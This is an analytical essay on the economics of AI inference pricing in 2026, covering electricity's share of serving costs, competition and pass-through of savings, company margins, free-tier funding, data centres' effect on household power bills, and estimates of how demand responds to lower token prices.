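**The war in Iran.** The war, which began on 28 February 2026, could have raised token prices by raising data centres' power bills, but no study appears to have looked for this effect. Ramp's effective price peaked in March, the first full month of the war, but was far lower by September. US industrial electricity cost about 10% more in June than in Epoch's model, though the two averages are weighted differently. A rise of that size would add 0.7% to the cost of running Epoch's site. Going by the Carnegie model, sites that burn their own gas are not much more exposed.

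Chinese sellers raised their prices early in 2026. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) attributes the increases to growing demand from coding tools and agents, with higher prices helping to ration scarce computing power and protect margins. From May, several of the same companies cut prices to win customers. None of these changes looks like a response to fuel costs.

The argument that electricity sets the price of AI is especially common in writing about China. Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, argues that models are becoming interchangeable, so companies will compete on price, which depends on the supply and cost of electricity. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, also thinks electricity could be one of the biggest factors in the AI race. In Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology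 improves* (2026), an anonymous technician at a Beijing AI company says cheaper chips and electricity have helped lower prices, as has a state programme that moves computing to China's west.

No study appears to have measured whether Chinese electricity subsidies have reached token prices, but the recent price cuts are probably too large for subsidies to explain much of them. In May, Xiaomi cut some of its prices by up to 99%, and DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. A subsidy that halved the price of power would lower costs by 3.5% at Epoch's 7% electricity share. Even if Chinese operators used less efficient chips that raised this share to a fifth, the saving would be 10%. Huang (2026), in *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs*, reports an analysis in which restricted access to the best chips is the heaviest cost burden.

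The Global Times article also quotes an insider who says that DeepSeek's prices are approaching the cost of the electricity. This may be true of cached input, which DeepSeek sold for as little as 0.02 yuan (about 0.3 US cents) per million tokens, but it seems unlikely for DeepSeek's prices as a whole. Zhou cites reporting that DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026. At that margin, chips, storage, networks, upkeep and electricity together cost about 17% of revenue, so electricity alone must have cost much less.

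Zhou also reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the API business should earn back the cost of its equipment within ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, a sixth of revenue covers its purchase price. Under this pricing rule, getting more tokens out of each chip lowers the price, because the equipment cost is spread over more tokens, but saving electricity alone doesn't.

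### Smaller models, software, chips, competition and subsidy

No source cleanly separates these causes of the price fall. Du comes closest, attributing 103.7% of the fall in cost to a residual and −0.9% to GPU hardware. The residual is whatever the measured inputs don't explain, and Du interprets it as progress in software and model design. It could also include thinner profit margins, since Du uses list prices, and the extra speed of newer chips, if Du measured hardware only by its price. The figures show that chips didn't get cheaper, but better chips may still have contributed to the fall in cost.

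A thousandfold fall in price is about ten halvings. Newer chips probably account for one or two of them, since the step from the H100 to the B200 provided a little over one.

Smaller models and better designs probably account for more. Du gives the example of a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts computation 18-fold, or by about four halvings, compared with using them all. According to DeepSeek's own report, cited in *Position*, its V4 design needs about 27% of the previous version's computation per token, or nearly two more halvings. These gains can't simply be added up, because GPT-4's design is secret and nobody outside OpenAI knows the starting point. Most of them save both energy and chip time.

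A price can fall by much more than the cost saving behind it. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. It credited its larger model Sol, which had rewritten the code that runs on the chips and improved how requests were spread between servers. According to a figure from OpenAI that Willison quotes, the code and related work cut serving costs by 20%.

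OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, but the savings it described lowered the cost of serving Luna by only 20%. The new price covers the new cost only if the old price was at least four times the old cost. Otherwise, OpenAI either now sells Luna at a loss or had other savings that it did not describe. Electricity would account for one or two percentage points of the 20% saving.

Competition is the most likely reason for the rest. By November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all charged $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on their small models, at least for shorter prompts. OpenAI also gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same price as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released a week earlier. Different models on different hardware are unlikely to cost exactly the same to run, so the companies were probably matching each other's prices. Zhou reports that most Chinese developers take a similar approach, first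 choosing a price band that suits the model's place in the market and then measuring their costs before launch.

Du dates the start of strong competition to May 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level ability from $30 to $5 and DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents. Du's statistical test found a break in the price trend at that date, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because Du tried many dates, kept the one with the largest break, and had only 16 prices from before it. Demirer and colleagues provide better evidence, finding that the number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 between November 2024 and December 2025, mostly because of companies that run open-weight models. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open models and 0.9% for closed models.

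Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) points out that token prices also fell in 2026 while chip rents rose. Sellers must therefore have got more tokens out of each chip, moved customers to smaller models, or accepted thinner margins. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) says that the lowest prices are below serving cost and that private lenders are covering the difference. Subscriptions can be cheaper still. In June, Willison was paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each and using about $1,000 worth of tokens from each, at API prices. Tunguz expects sellers to cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and to raise them when cash is short. If so, part of the recent fall could reverse without any change in what a token costs to make.

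### Why the bill per task can rise

What a customer pays for a finished piece of work is a product:

cost per task = calls to the model × tokens per call × average price per token

The bill can rise while the price per token falls if the other two factors grow faster than the price falls, and reasoning and agents increase both. In October, agent requests on OpenRouter averaged 86,200 tokens and human requests averaged 3,500. At early-November prices, the average agent request cost about 1.0 cent and the average human request about 0.14 cents, although the agent request cost less than a third as much per token.

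Agents also make many more requests, averaging 112 turns per conversation compared with 6 for humans. If each turn is one request, a human conversation cost a little under 1 cent and an agent's about $1.16, roughly 130 times as much.

Models with the same price per token can also differ in how many tokens they need. Artificial Analysis runs its set of tests on each new model and publishes the total cost, which Willison quotes. GPT-6 Astra, priced at $10 for input and $50 for output, cost $5,324 to test. Claude Opus 5.5, priced at $4 and $20, cost $8,708, which is 64% more despite its lower price per token. Both ran at their highest effort setting, where they reason at great length.

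The small models that cost $0.10 and $0.50 show how much the effort setting matters. Claude Haiku 5.5 cost 4 cents per task at low effort and 25 cents at a high setting, and its score rose from about 19 to 34.5. The extra reasoning also takes more energy. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues found that accuracy improved when a model reasoned for longer, but energy use rose faster, so the accuracy gained per joule fell by up to two-thirds.

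A seller can raise the price of a task without changing its listed prices. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it kept the previous model's standard price but changed how the software splits text into tokens. Willison counted the tokens in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found 42% more than before in English, 33% more in Spanish and only 1% more in Chinese. A customer would therefore have paid 42% more to have the model read the English version.

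According to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026), businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, even though tokens became cheaper. Uber, the ride-hailing company, spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and later limited employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. By October, the top 1% of Ramp's customers were spending $10,200 per employee per month, and the median firm $16.32.

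Someone who asks 20 short questions a day would pay about $10 a year at the average human price on OpenRouter, including about 20 cents for electricity. Someone who gives an agent one job every working day would pay about $290 a year. Cheaper tokens have made ordinary chat cost almost nothing, but agent work is still too expensive for people with little money.

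## Company accounts: who keeps the savings and who bears the costs

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by far more than the savings it described, but a seller can also keep its savings. How much it passes on to buyers depends largely on how much competition it faces. Company accounts show roughly who is making money at the moment.

### When a lower cost becomes a lower price

Suppose nobody would buy a chatbot subscription at $10 a month, each dollar off the price brings in 100,000 subscribers, and serving each subscriber costs $4 a month. If many companies sell the same service, any company that charges much more than $4 loses customers to a rival, so the price settles near $4 and about 600,000 people subscribe. If a new method then cuts every company's cost to $2, competition pushes the price down to about $2, so buyers get the whole saving and about 800,000 people subscribe.

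A monopolist sets the price that maximizes profit, which is (price − cost) × subscribers. At a cost of $4, that price is $7, which brings in 300,000 subscribers and a monthly profit of $900,000. The table shows some of its options after the cost falls to $2.

| Price | Subscribers | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | 300,000 | $1.5 million |
| $6 | 400,000 | $1.6 million |
| $5 | 500,000 | $1.5 million |

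The $2 fall in cost lowers the most profitable price by only $1, to $6. A monopolist with a straight-line demand curve passes on half of any saving, because the most profitable price is halfway between the cost and the price at which nobody buys.

Saving electricity alone has little effect in either market. Electricity makes up 7% of the $4 cost, or 28 cents, so halving it saves 14 cents. Competing sellers would lower their price from $4 to $3.86. The monopolist would lower its price from $7 to $6.93, or 1%, and gain 7,000 subscribers. The rule for price cuts gives the same result: 50% × 7% × (4 ÷ 7) × 0.5 = 1%.

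A monopolist doesn't always pass on half of a cost saving, though. If a 1% price cut always raised sales by 2%, the most profitable price would be twice the cost, so each dollar saved would take $2 off the price. No one seems to know the shape of the demand curve for AI services, so half is only a reasonable guess for a seller with little competition.

Competitive sellers don't always pass on everything, either. If only one of them finds the saving, the market price hardly moves, and that seller keeps the extra profit until the others copy the method. Sellers also need room to expand. The textbook formula for a competitive market is:

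pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + price elasticity)

Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in output that follows a one per cent rise in price. If every data centre is full and nobody can get more chips, supply elasticity is zero. Buyers then compete for the same number of tokens whatever the electricity costs, and sellers keep the whole saving. Over several years companies can build more data centres, so it rises and pass-through gets closer to 1.

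A saving may also pass through more than one company before it reaches buyers. If a monopolist cloud company rents chips to a monopolist AI developer, and demand is linear, each passes on half of what it saves, so buyers get a quarter of the original saving.

### Profits along the chain

Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or 56 cents per dollar of sales, in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, according to the news agency Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A GB300 rack costs nearly $5 million. If nine-tenths of that goes to Nvidia at its average margin, the company earns about $2.5 million on the rack, while five years of electricity to run it costs about $0.6 million at Epoch's price. Stronger competition between chip makers could therefore lower the cost of AI more than free electricity would.

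Chip owners also make money. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the owner of a GB300 keeps more than half of the retail rent, though large customers presumably negotiate lower rates. Model developers pay a lot of this rent. About 81% of OpenAI's 2025 cost of revenue went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

If a company rents hardware at a fixed hourly rate that includes power, the owner keeps any saving on electricity until the contract comes up for renewal. But the tenant benefits from a saving in hardware time straight away, because it gets more tokens out of each hour.

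A model developer can have a positive gross margin and still make an operating loss. Gross margin subtracts only the cost of providing the service, while operating margin also subtracts training, research, marketing and other running costs. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and a cost of revenue that John Quiggin rounds to $8 billion, which gives a gross margin of about 39%. Its total costs were $34 billion, so it made an operating loss of $20.92 billion. If electricity was 7% of the cost of revenue, halving the electricity cost would have saved about $0.28 billion, or just over 1% of that loss.

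OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which leaves out stock-based pay, was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Wall Street Journal reporting. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 in one quarter. But adjusted costs rose by about $4 billion, so OpenAI spent all of the extra revenue, and more, on expansion.

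Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public. According to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026), compute and infrastructure took 48% of its revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That looks too low, because the margin would have been 52% even if all the compute spending had gone on serving customers.

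Estimates of Anthropic's margin on inference alone are much higher. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* cites, second-hand, a SemiAnalysis estimate that this margin rose from about 38% to over 70%. The 85% in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, published by The Information, can't be the margin after all of the company's compute costs. If it is the margin on paid inference, serving paying customers cost 15% of revenue, and most of the compute bill went on training, research and free use.

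Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens it sells or what it earns and spends per token. They want regulators to require these figures, as regulators already do for the price and production cost of a barrel of oil. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power, and it doesn't disclose what it pays each of them. Outsiders therefore can't directly measure how much of its savings it passes on to customers.

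Price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is an average cut of about 3.4% on revenue of $17 billion. Compute costs rose 77% in the same quarter while revenue rose 47%, so a fall in total compute costs can't explain the cuts. Nolan thinks competitors' lower prices may be the reason. Anthropic's cost per token may still have fallen, since compute costs probably include training.

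Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft, because it usually contracts for computing power 12 to 18 months ahead and has to pay whether or not customers use it. When it has spare capacity, an extra token costs almost nothing to produce, so it has a strong reason to cut prices. In the third quarter it had too little capacity and spent $5 billion, about half its compute bill, on short-term capacity that cost much more than its long-term contracts. A technique that saved hardware time would have let Anthropic rent less of this capacity, but one that saved only electricity would not.

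### Open-weight models as a test of competition

Open-weight models come closest to the competitive market in the example, because any company with suitable chips can host them. Demirer and colleagues found that more than 20 hosts sold some of these models in 2025, and open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores. If hosts sell near cost and a comparable closed model costs the same to run, as much as 90% of the closed model's price goes to something other than running it.

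Neither condition is certain. Closed models may be larger, and their developers keep the size secret. Hosts may also earn more than the comparison suggests. In early 2025, DeepSeek published a theoretical margin for a day of running its open-weight models V3 and R1. It put the cost of the chips it used at $87,072, assuming $2 an hour for each, and calculated that its revenue would have been $562,027 if it had billed every token at R1's price. That is a profit of 545% of cost, or 85% of revenue. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower, because V3 was cheaper, its app and website were free, and it gave discounts at night.

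Zhou's figure of 82.9% for DeepSeek's API business in 2026 suggests that the company can earn a margin of this size on paid use, even though other hosts can sell the same models. A likely explanation is that DeepSeek runs its own models much more cheaply than its rivals, so the price reflects the costs of less efficient hosts and DeepSeek keeps the difference.

The gap may also have narrowed since 2025. In November 2026, Doubleword charged 64% less for output from V4-Flash than OpenAI did for GPT-6 Luna, although the two models may not be equally capable.

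Open models made up less than 30% of the tokens in Demirer's data, despite their much lower prices. If they cost a tenth as much per token as closed models on average, a 30% share of tokens would be only about 4% of spending. Buyers therefore seem to want much that the benchmark scores don't measure.

Part of the difference comes from abilities that matter for particular jobs. Programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play use much weaker ones. Buyers also pay for new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026). That makes it hard for a rival to win those customers with a cheap copy of last year's best model.

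Habit and convenience probably matter too. More than half of the firms in Demirer's Microsoft Azure data used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several still relied on one for over 90% of their use. On OpenRouter, customers who moved to new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet models came mainly from older versions of Sonnet. Customers who buy through Amazon or Google may also prefer to keep one supplier and one bill.

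Sellers of closed models can keep part of the savings from efficiency without losing many customers. Some of what they keep repays the cost of training, which the hosts of open models don't bear. Someone who needs only an ordinary model can already buy one at close to a competitive price, and most of the savings should reach that person. Someone who needs the newest model depends more on how much the seller chooses to pass on.

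### Who pays for free use

More than 90% of American AI users use free chatbots, according to Ostrovsky. Subscribers, business customers, investors and advertisers pay for this use, in proportions that companies don't publish. Businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Investors cover the losses, which exceeded customer payments in the third quarter of 2026.

Subscriptions don't always leave money for free users. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining inference cost*). The accounts may also understate the cost of free use. A commenter on Quiggin's post passed on a suggestion that OpenAI counts part of that cost as marketing. Quiggin replied that adding the marketing budget to the cost of revenue would turn a small profit into a small loss.

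OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were on track to earn $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is only about 2.5% of the company's annualised third-quarter revenue, and about $1 a year for each of its roughly one billion weekly users.

One dollar would pay for seven to nine short chat questions a day for a year. Twenty such questions a day use 15 to 21 cents' worth of electricity a year, and if electricity is 7% of the total serving cost, that total is $2 to $3. OpenAI probably gets fewer questions per dollar because it rents much of its hardware.

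Rijo's article uses an advertising rate of $25 per thousand views, or 2.5 cents per view. The table compares this with the API price of a request with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer.

| Model | API price per request | Requests that one advert view pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.00045 | 56 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $0.009 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, with 10,000 reasoning tokens | $0.109 | 0.2 |

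Advertising can cover the cost of a small model many times over, but not the cost of long reasoning by a strong one. Advertisers usually pay less to reach people with little money. At $1 per thousand ad views, one view would still cover two Haiku requests, but only a ninth of a short Argon request. Large enough savings on inference could therefore make it worthwhile to offer free chatbots in more countries.

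A company that saves money on free users can spend the savings in several ways. Suppose its fixed budget pays for 10 free answers a day per person. Halving the electricity bill lowers the cost per answer by 3.5%, so the same budget pays for 10.4 answers. Halving the hardware time as well raises that to 20. The company could instead keep the limit at 10 and offer a model that costs twice as much to run, spend the savings on training, or keep them as profit.

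More efficient AI doesn't guarantee a more generous free tier. Google reported that the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Yet in October 2026 it cut the models available to free Gemini accounts from three to one, Flash-Lite, and kept the more expensive models for paying customers. Demand for computing power had grown in the meantime, so the free tier might have been even more limited without the efficiency gains.

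Training competes with free users for the same chips. Ostrovsky writes that the savings from better software and hardware have been smaller than the growth in the size of models. AI companies also use many times as much computing power on experiments as on the final training run. A company trying to release its next model quickly can readily use any chips that efficiency frees up for training and experiments.

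### Households near data centres

Some people bear costs of AI without using it. Building a data centre can raise or lower the electricity bills of nearby households, because everyone on a grid shares the cost of power lines and other equipment. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the utility needs no new equipment, the charge falls to 8 cents. If the utility instead has to spend an extra $50 million a year on equipment and spreads that over all its customers, the charge rises to 12 cents.

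In a 2025 study that Ostrovsky cites, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity use grew tended to have lower average retail prices. Prices in the states with the highest concentrations of data centres, such as Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

This doesn't show that data centres made power cheaper for households. Developers look for places with cheap power, which could produce the same pattern. The average price across all customers can also fall when big industrial buyers, who usually pay lower rates, account for more of the power sold, even if household rates stay the same.

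More recently, though, wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase, or up to 19 percentage points, to data centres. The effect on household bills is smaller because they also include delivery costs. Virginia is part of this region, so its small price rises up to 2025 may not have lasted.

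Some industry observers blame the grid operator's forecasts for the increase. The Washington think tank ITIF explains in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* that utilities in some regions pay power plants a reservation fee based on forecasts of future demand, so households can pay for a data centre before anyone builds it. Developers also file duplicate and speculative requests for grid connections, which makes future demand look larger than it will be. Texas relies less on forecasts, and its prices rose much less even though it also attracted many data centres.

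ITIF concludes that market rules are to blame, not data centres themselves. The contrast with Texas supports this, but in regions with reservation fees, households still pay more because of expected data centres. Better rules could spare them this cost, for example by making developers pay for the equipment they need. Quiggin also thinks the problem can be fixed.

More efficient inference would help these households only if data centres drew less power as a result. So far, data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year despite large gains in efficiency. An average American home uses about 10,600 kilowatt-hours a year, so a price rise of one cent per kilowatt-hour costs it $106 a year. If each chatbot answer took half the electricity, someone who asks 20 questions a day would save at most about a thousandth of that amount.

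The cost could be much higher in countries without enough power for everyone. D. S. Battistoli, a commenter on Quiggin's post, describes a debate in Africa over whether new power plants should first supply industry or homes without electricity, and expects data centres to make that choice harder. African countries could buy tokens from abroad, but the money leaving would further strain their balance of payments.

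## Demand studies and price cuts: how much more people use AI when it is cheaper

The last factor in the rule that links saved electricity to extra use is price elasticity, which is hard to measure for AI. Sellers charge more for better models, which customers prefer, so a simple comparison can make it look as if high prices attract customers. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which covers companies' use of Anthropic's Claude models through the API, tasks that cost 1% more were about 3% more common, presumably because Claude is most useful for the costlier tasks.

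Anthropic's researchers found that, among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1% more were used 0.29% less. By this estimate, which they call preliminary, making a task 10% cheaper would raise its use by only about 3%. The estimate may not predict how customers would respond to a change in listed prices, because tasks probably differ in cost mainly because they use different numbers of tokens.

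### The same model from different hosts

Demirer and colleagues avoided the quality problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, so the model's ability can't explain why one host sells more of it than another. They collected each host's prices and daily token sales from OpenRouter's web pages, which show sales by host from April 2025 on. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, often at young companies. The group also had records of individual firms' daily use on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where established firms are probably more common. But Microsoft runs the Azure models itself, so there are no rival hosts to compare, and the elasticity estimates come only from OpenRouter.

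Their regression has one observation per host, model and day, 32,539 in all:

log(tokens sold) = fixed effects − elasticity × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and context length

Context length is the longest text the host accepts. The fixed effects control for whatever the observations in a group have in common, and the estimate depends on which groups the regression uses.

| What the fixed effects absorb | Elasticity | Standard error |
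|---|---|---|
| Differences between dates | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Differences between dates and between models | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Daily changes in demand for each model, and each host's usual sales of it | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The elasticity estimate of 0.55 is too low because it comes from comparing different models, and the better ones sell well at high prices. The group prefers an estimate of 1.11, which comes from comparing hosts of the same model on the same day and adjusting for hosts that always sell more. Its standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below one.

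This estimate almost certainly overstates how much the whole market would respond. Suppose a host cuts its price by 10% and its sales rise from 100 tokens to 111. If nine of the extra 11 came from rival hosts, only two are new. If every host cut its price by 10%, none would take sales from the others, each would sell about two more tokens, and the elasticity for the market would be 0.2. The figure of nine is invented, but some switching is inevitable when the product is identical. OpenRouter also lets customers leave the choice of host to its software, which favours low prices, so part of the measured response comes from that software rather than from customers' own choices.

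However, estimates based on daily price differences miss responses that take longer than a day. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimate in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that about 12% of OpenRouter's customers reconsider their choice of model in any week. At that rate, a price change has had 47% of its effect after four weeks and 89% after sixteen. A company that has never used AI may take years to decide. Demirer and colleagues say the long-run response could be much larger, and cite the huge growth in token use as a possible sign of this.

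Their regression also can't capture new products, so they looked separately at model releases. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in February 2025, was cheap and fast but not among the strongest models. OpenRouter's total volume grew along with use of the model, so it seems to have enlarged the market. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly replaced older ones. But these comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of a release, on a platform that was growing quickly anyway.

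The study doesn't include people who pay nothing per token. It covers business use through APIs, not chatbots, and leaves out free requests where it can. Its regression uses the logarithm of price, which is undefined at zero, so it couldn't include free requests anyway.

### Estimates from 2026

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, also tried to measure demand for closed models. Only 0.02% of the price variation in the data came from changes in an individual model's posted price, which is far too little to estimate how demand responds. Lisk therefore sorted each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and followed the average price of each group over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. The average elasticity was 0.78.

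A group's average price also falls when its customers move to a cheaper model within it, so customers' choices cause part of the price change. Lisk corrects for this with data on the number and quality of competing products, but the result still depends on a guess about the size of the market. The elasticity is 0.78 if the whole market is twice OpenRouter's volume, and 1.10 if it is one and a half times that volume.

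Lisk's model also implies a figure of about 0.1 for a price cut by every seller at once, though the study doesn't report it. This is the price coefficient, 0.211, multiplied by the half of the market that Lisk assumes lies outside OpenRouter. If that assumption is right, most of the 0.78 comes from customers switching between products.

In a paper dated 2 December 2026, Zhang and colleagues followed 261 model versions from February 2024 to May 2026 and estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for the median version. They hoped to use DeepSeek's cheap releases of January 2025 as a natural experiment, but the same method gave similar results for every other eight-week window, so it wasn't measuring the effect of a price shock. They describe their estimate as a comparison between more expensive and cheaper versions. It is probably too low if the more expensive ones have advantages that benchmarks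 miss.

Two of their other methods give higher figures. The first uses sales after sellers changed their list prices, adjusted for slow switching, and gives an estimate of 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49. The second uses sellers' margins. A seller that maximises profit wouldn't leave its price where the elasticity is below one, because a higher price would bring in more revenue with fewer tokens to serve. From a typical gross margin of 73%, Zhang and colleagues infer an elasticity between 1.4 and 1.9, and a related calculation goes as high as 2. But if sellers keep prices low to win customers, as many seem to, their margins are thinner and this method overstates the elasticity.

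The table shows how much use would change under each estimate if the price fell by 3.5%, the most that halving the electricity bill could lower it, and if the price halved, as it could if the same chips produced twice as many tokens.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Extra use if the price falls 3.5% | Extra use if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic Economic Index report*, similar tasks | 0.29 | 1% | 22% |
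| Zhang and colleagues, model versions | 0.7 | 2.5% | 62% |
| Lisk, groups of models | 0.78 | 3% | 72% |
| Demirer and colleagues, hosts of one model | 1.11 | 4% | 116% |
| Zhang and colleagues, highest figure from prices | 2 | 7% | 300% |

Most of these figures include customers switching between sellers, so total use would rise less, at least at first. Even at the highest elasticity, halving the electricity bill would increase use by only 7%.

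The growth of OpenRouter looks like evidence for a much larger response. According to Zhang and colleagues, weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. For changes this large, the elasticity is a ratio of logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new use ÷ old use) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

The average price customers paid fell by 17% a year. If that had caused all the growth in use, the elasticity would be about 19, which is implausibly high. The price of a given level of ability fell by 71% a year, which gives an elasticity of about 3. That is less implausible, but it still leaves out any effect of better models, the arrival of agents or the spread of OpenRouter itself.

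### OpenAI's summer discounts

OpenAI's discounts in summer 2026 came closer to an experiment. For 19 days from 27 July, customers who bought GPT-5.6 Luna or the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra through OpenRouter got 50% off. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, so these customers then paid 90% less for Luna and 60% less for Terra than before the offer. The larger Sol stayed at full price until 17 August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the offer with the 19 days before it.

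| Model | Price | Daily tokens | Implied spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | −90% | × 13.8 | × 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Terra | −60% | × 5.6 | × 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Sol | unchanged | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | – |

The last two columns are approximate because the full discounts started three days into the offer. The models' newness probably doesn't explain much of the jump. New models usually gain customers in their first weeks, and all three came out on 9 July, but Sol gained only 11%. Sol's use also jumped when it got its own 50% discount.

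Customers clearly responded to the lower prices, but many of the tokens came from elsewhere. Luna and Terra rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on the platform, while competitors lost 5.3 percentage points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9. OpenRouter concludes that about three-quarters of the gain came from other companies. But shares must add up to 100%, so a competitor can lose share without losing customers, and competing models' token counts rose slightly. Some of the new volume may also have come from developers who had been buying directly from OpenAI, since the 50% discount applied only through OpenRouter.

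More than 100,000 customers used Luna or Terra during the offer. In the six days after it ended, 32% of them still used either model, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Prices had just doubled, yet the two models' daily volume was 38% higher than during the offer. A minority of large accounts must have grown fast enough to more than offset the usage lost from customers who left, and those accounts were evidently not responding to price alone.

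### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased England's coal use, because they made coal worth using in industries that had never used it. *Photons = Tokens* says that this paradox "applies directly to the token economy", and that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold.

Total spending is price × quantity, so if the price falls by 10% and use rises by 5%, spending falls by 5.5%. If use rises by 20%, spending grows by 8%. For small price cuts, spending grows only if the elasticity is above one. Demirer and colleagues assume that competition keeps the price equal to the cost, so that spending measures the resources that go into AI. Total resource use then grows, as the paradox requires, only if the elasticity is above one. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on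 using AI computation to secure digital currencies, proves the same rule for spending and predicts that AI inference will meet the condition, because lower prices make new applications viable.

Neither this expectation nor the claim in *Photons = Tokens* comes with a measured elasticity. *Photons = Tokens* cites the "explosion of demand" after DeepSeek's cheap release in January 2025, which Zhang and colleagues tried and failed to use as a price experiment. Demirer and colleagues conclude from their estimates that the paradox is unlikely in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), an early study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic, because a few dollars of tokens is little compared with what an hour of a programmer's time costs. But it finds some signs of the paradox for a few very cheap, fast models, which people used for far more tasks.

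Spending by large business customers doesn't settle the matter either. The top 1% of Ramp's customers cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August 2026, to about $7,200 a month, as Roytburg reported, while the prices they paid were falling. An elasticity below one would produce that drop. But by October the same group was spending about 40% more, and prices hadn't gone back up. Month-to-month changes in company budgets probably depend more on new models and on how managers feel about AI than on price.

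The condition is much stricter for electricity use. Suppose a technique cuts energy per token by 1% and leaves hardware time unchanged. If electricity is 7% of the cost and sellers pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 0.07%. Total electricity use would rise only if that price cut raised token use by more than 1%, which requires an elasticity above 14, far higher than any estimate. If the technique also cuts hardware time by 1%, the price falls by almost 1%, and the threshold is again about one.

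This suggests a tradeoff between helping the climate and helping poorer users. Where power supply doesn't limit output, a technique that saves only electricity reduces electricity use but does little for poorer users. A technique that also saves hardware time helps them more, but the extra use that follows offsets some of the electricity saving.

Access can widen without the Jevons paradox. With a price elasticity of 0.5, halving the price would raise use by 41% and cut total spending by 29%, so people would get more AI for less money.

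### More users or more use per user

Total use is the number of users multiplied by the use per user, so the elasticity has two parts:

elasticity of total use = elasticity of the number of users + elasticity of use per user

Only the number of users matters for first-time access, and none of the studies separates it from use per user. Most of the response to lower prices in their data seems to come from use per user. Everyone on OpenRouter has already set up an account to buy tokens, and after OpenAI's discounts ended, volume grew while most of the customers who had used the two models left. OpenAI's *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT 5.6* suggests that businesses have Sol plan a coding job and Luna write the code and run the tests. A company that follows this advice may use many more tokens without giving AI access to anyone who lacked it.

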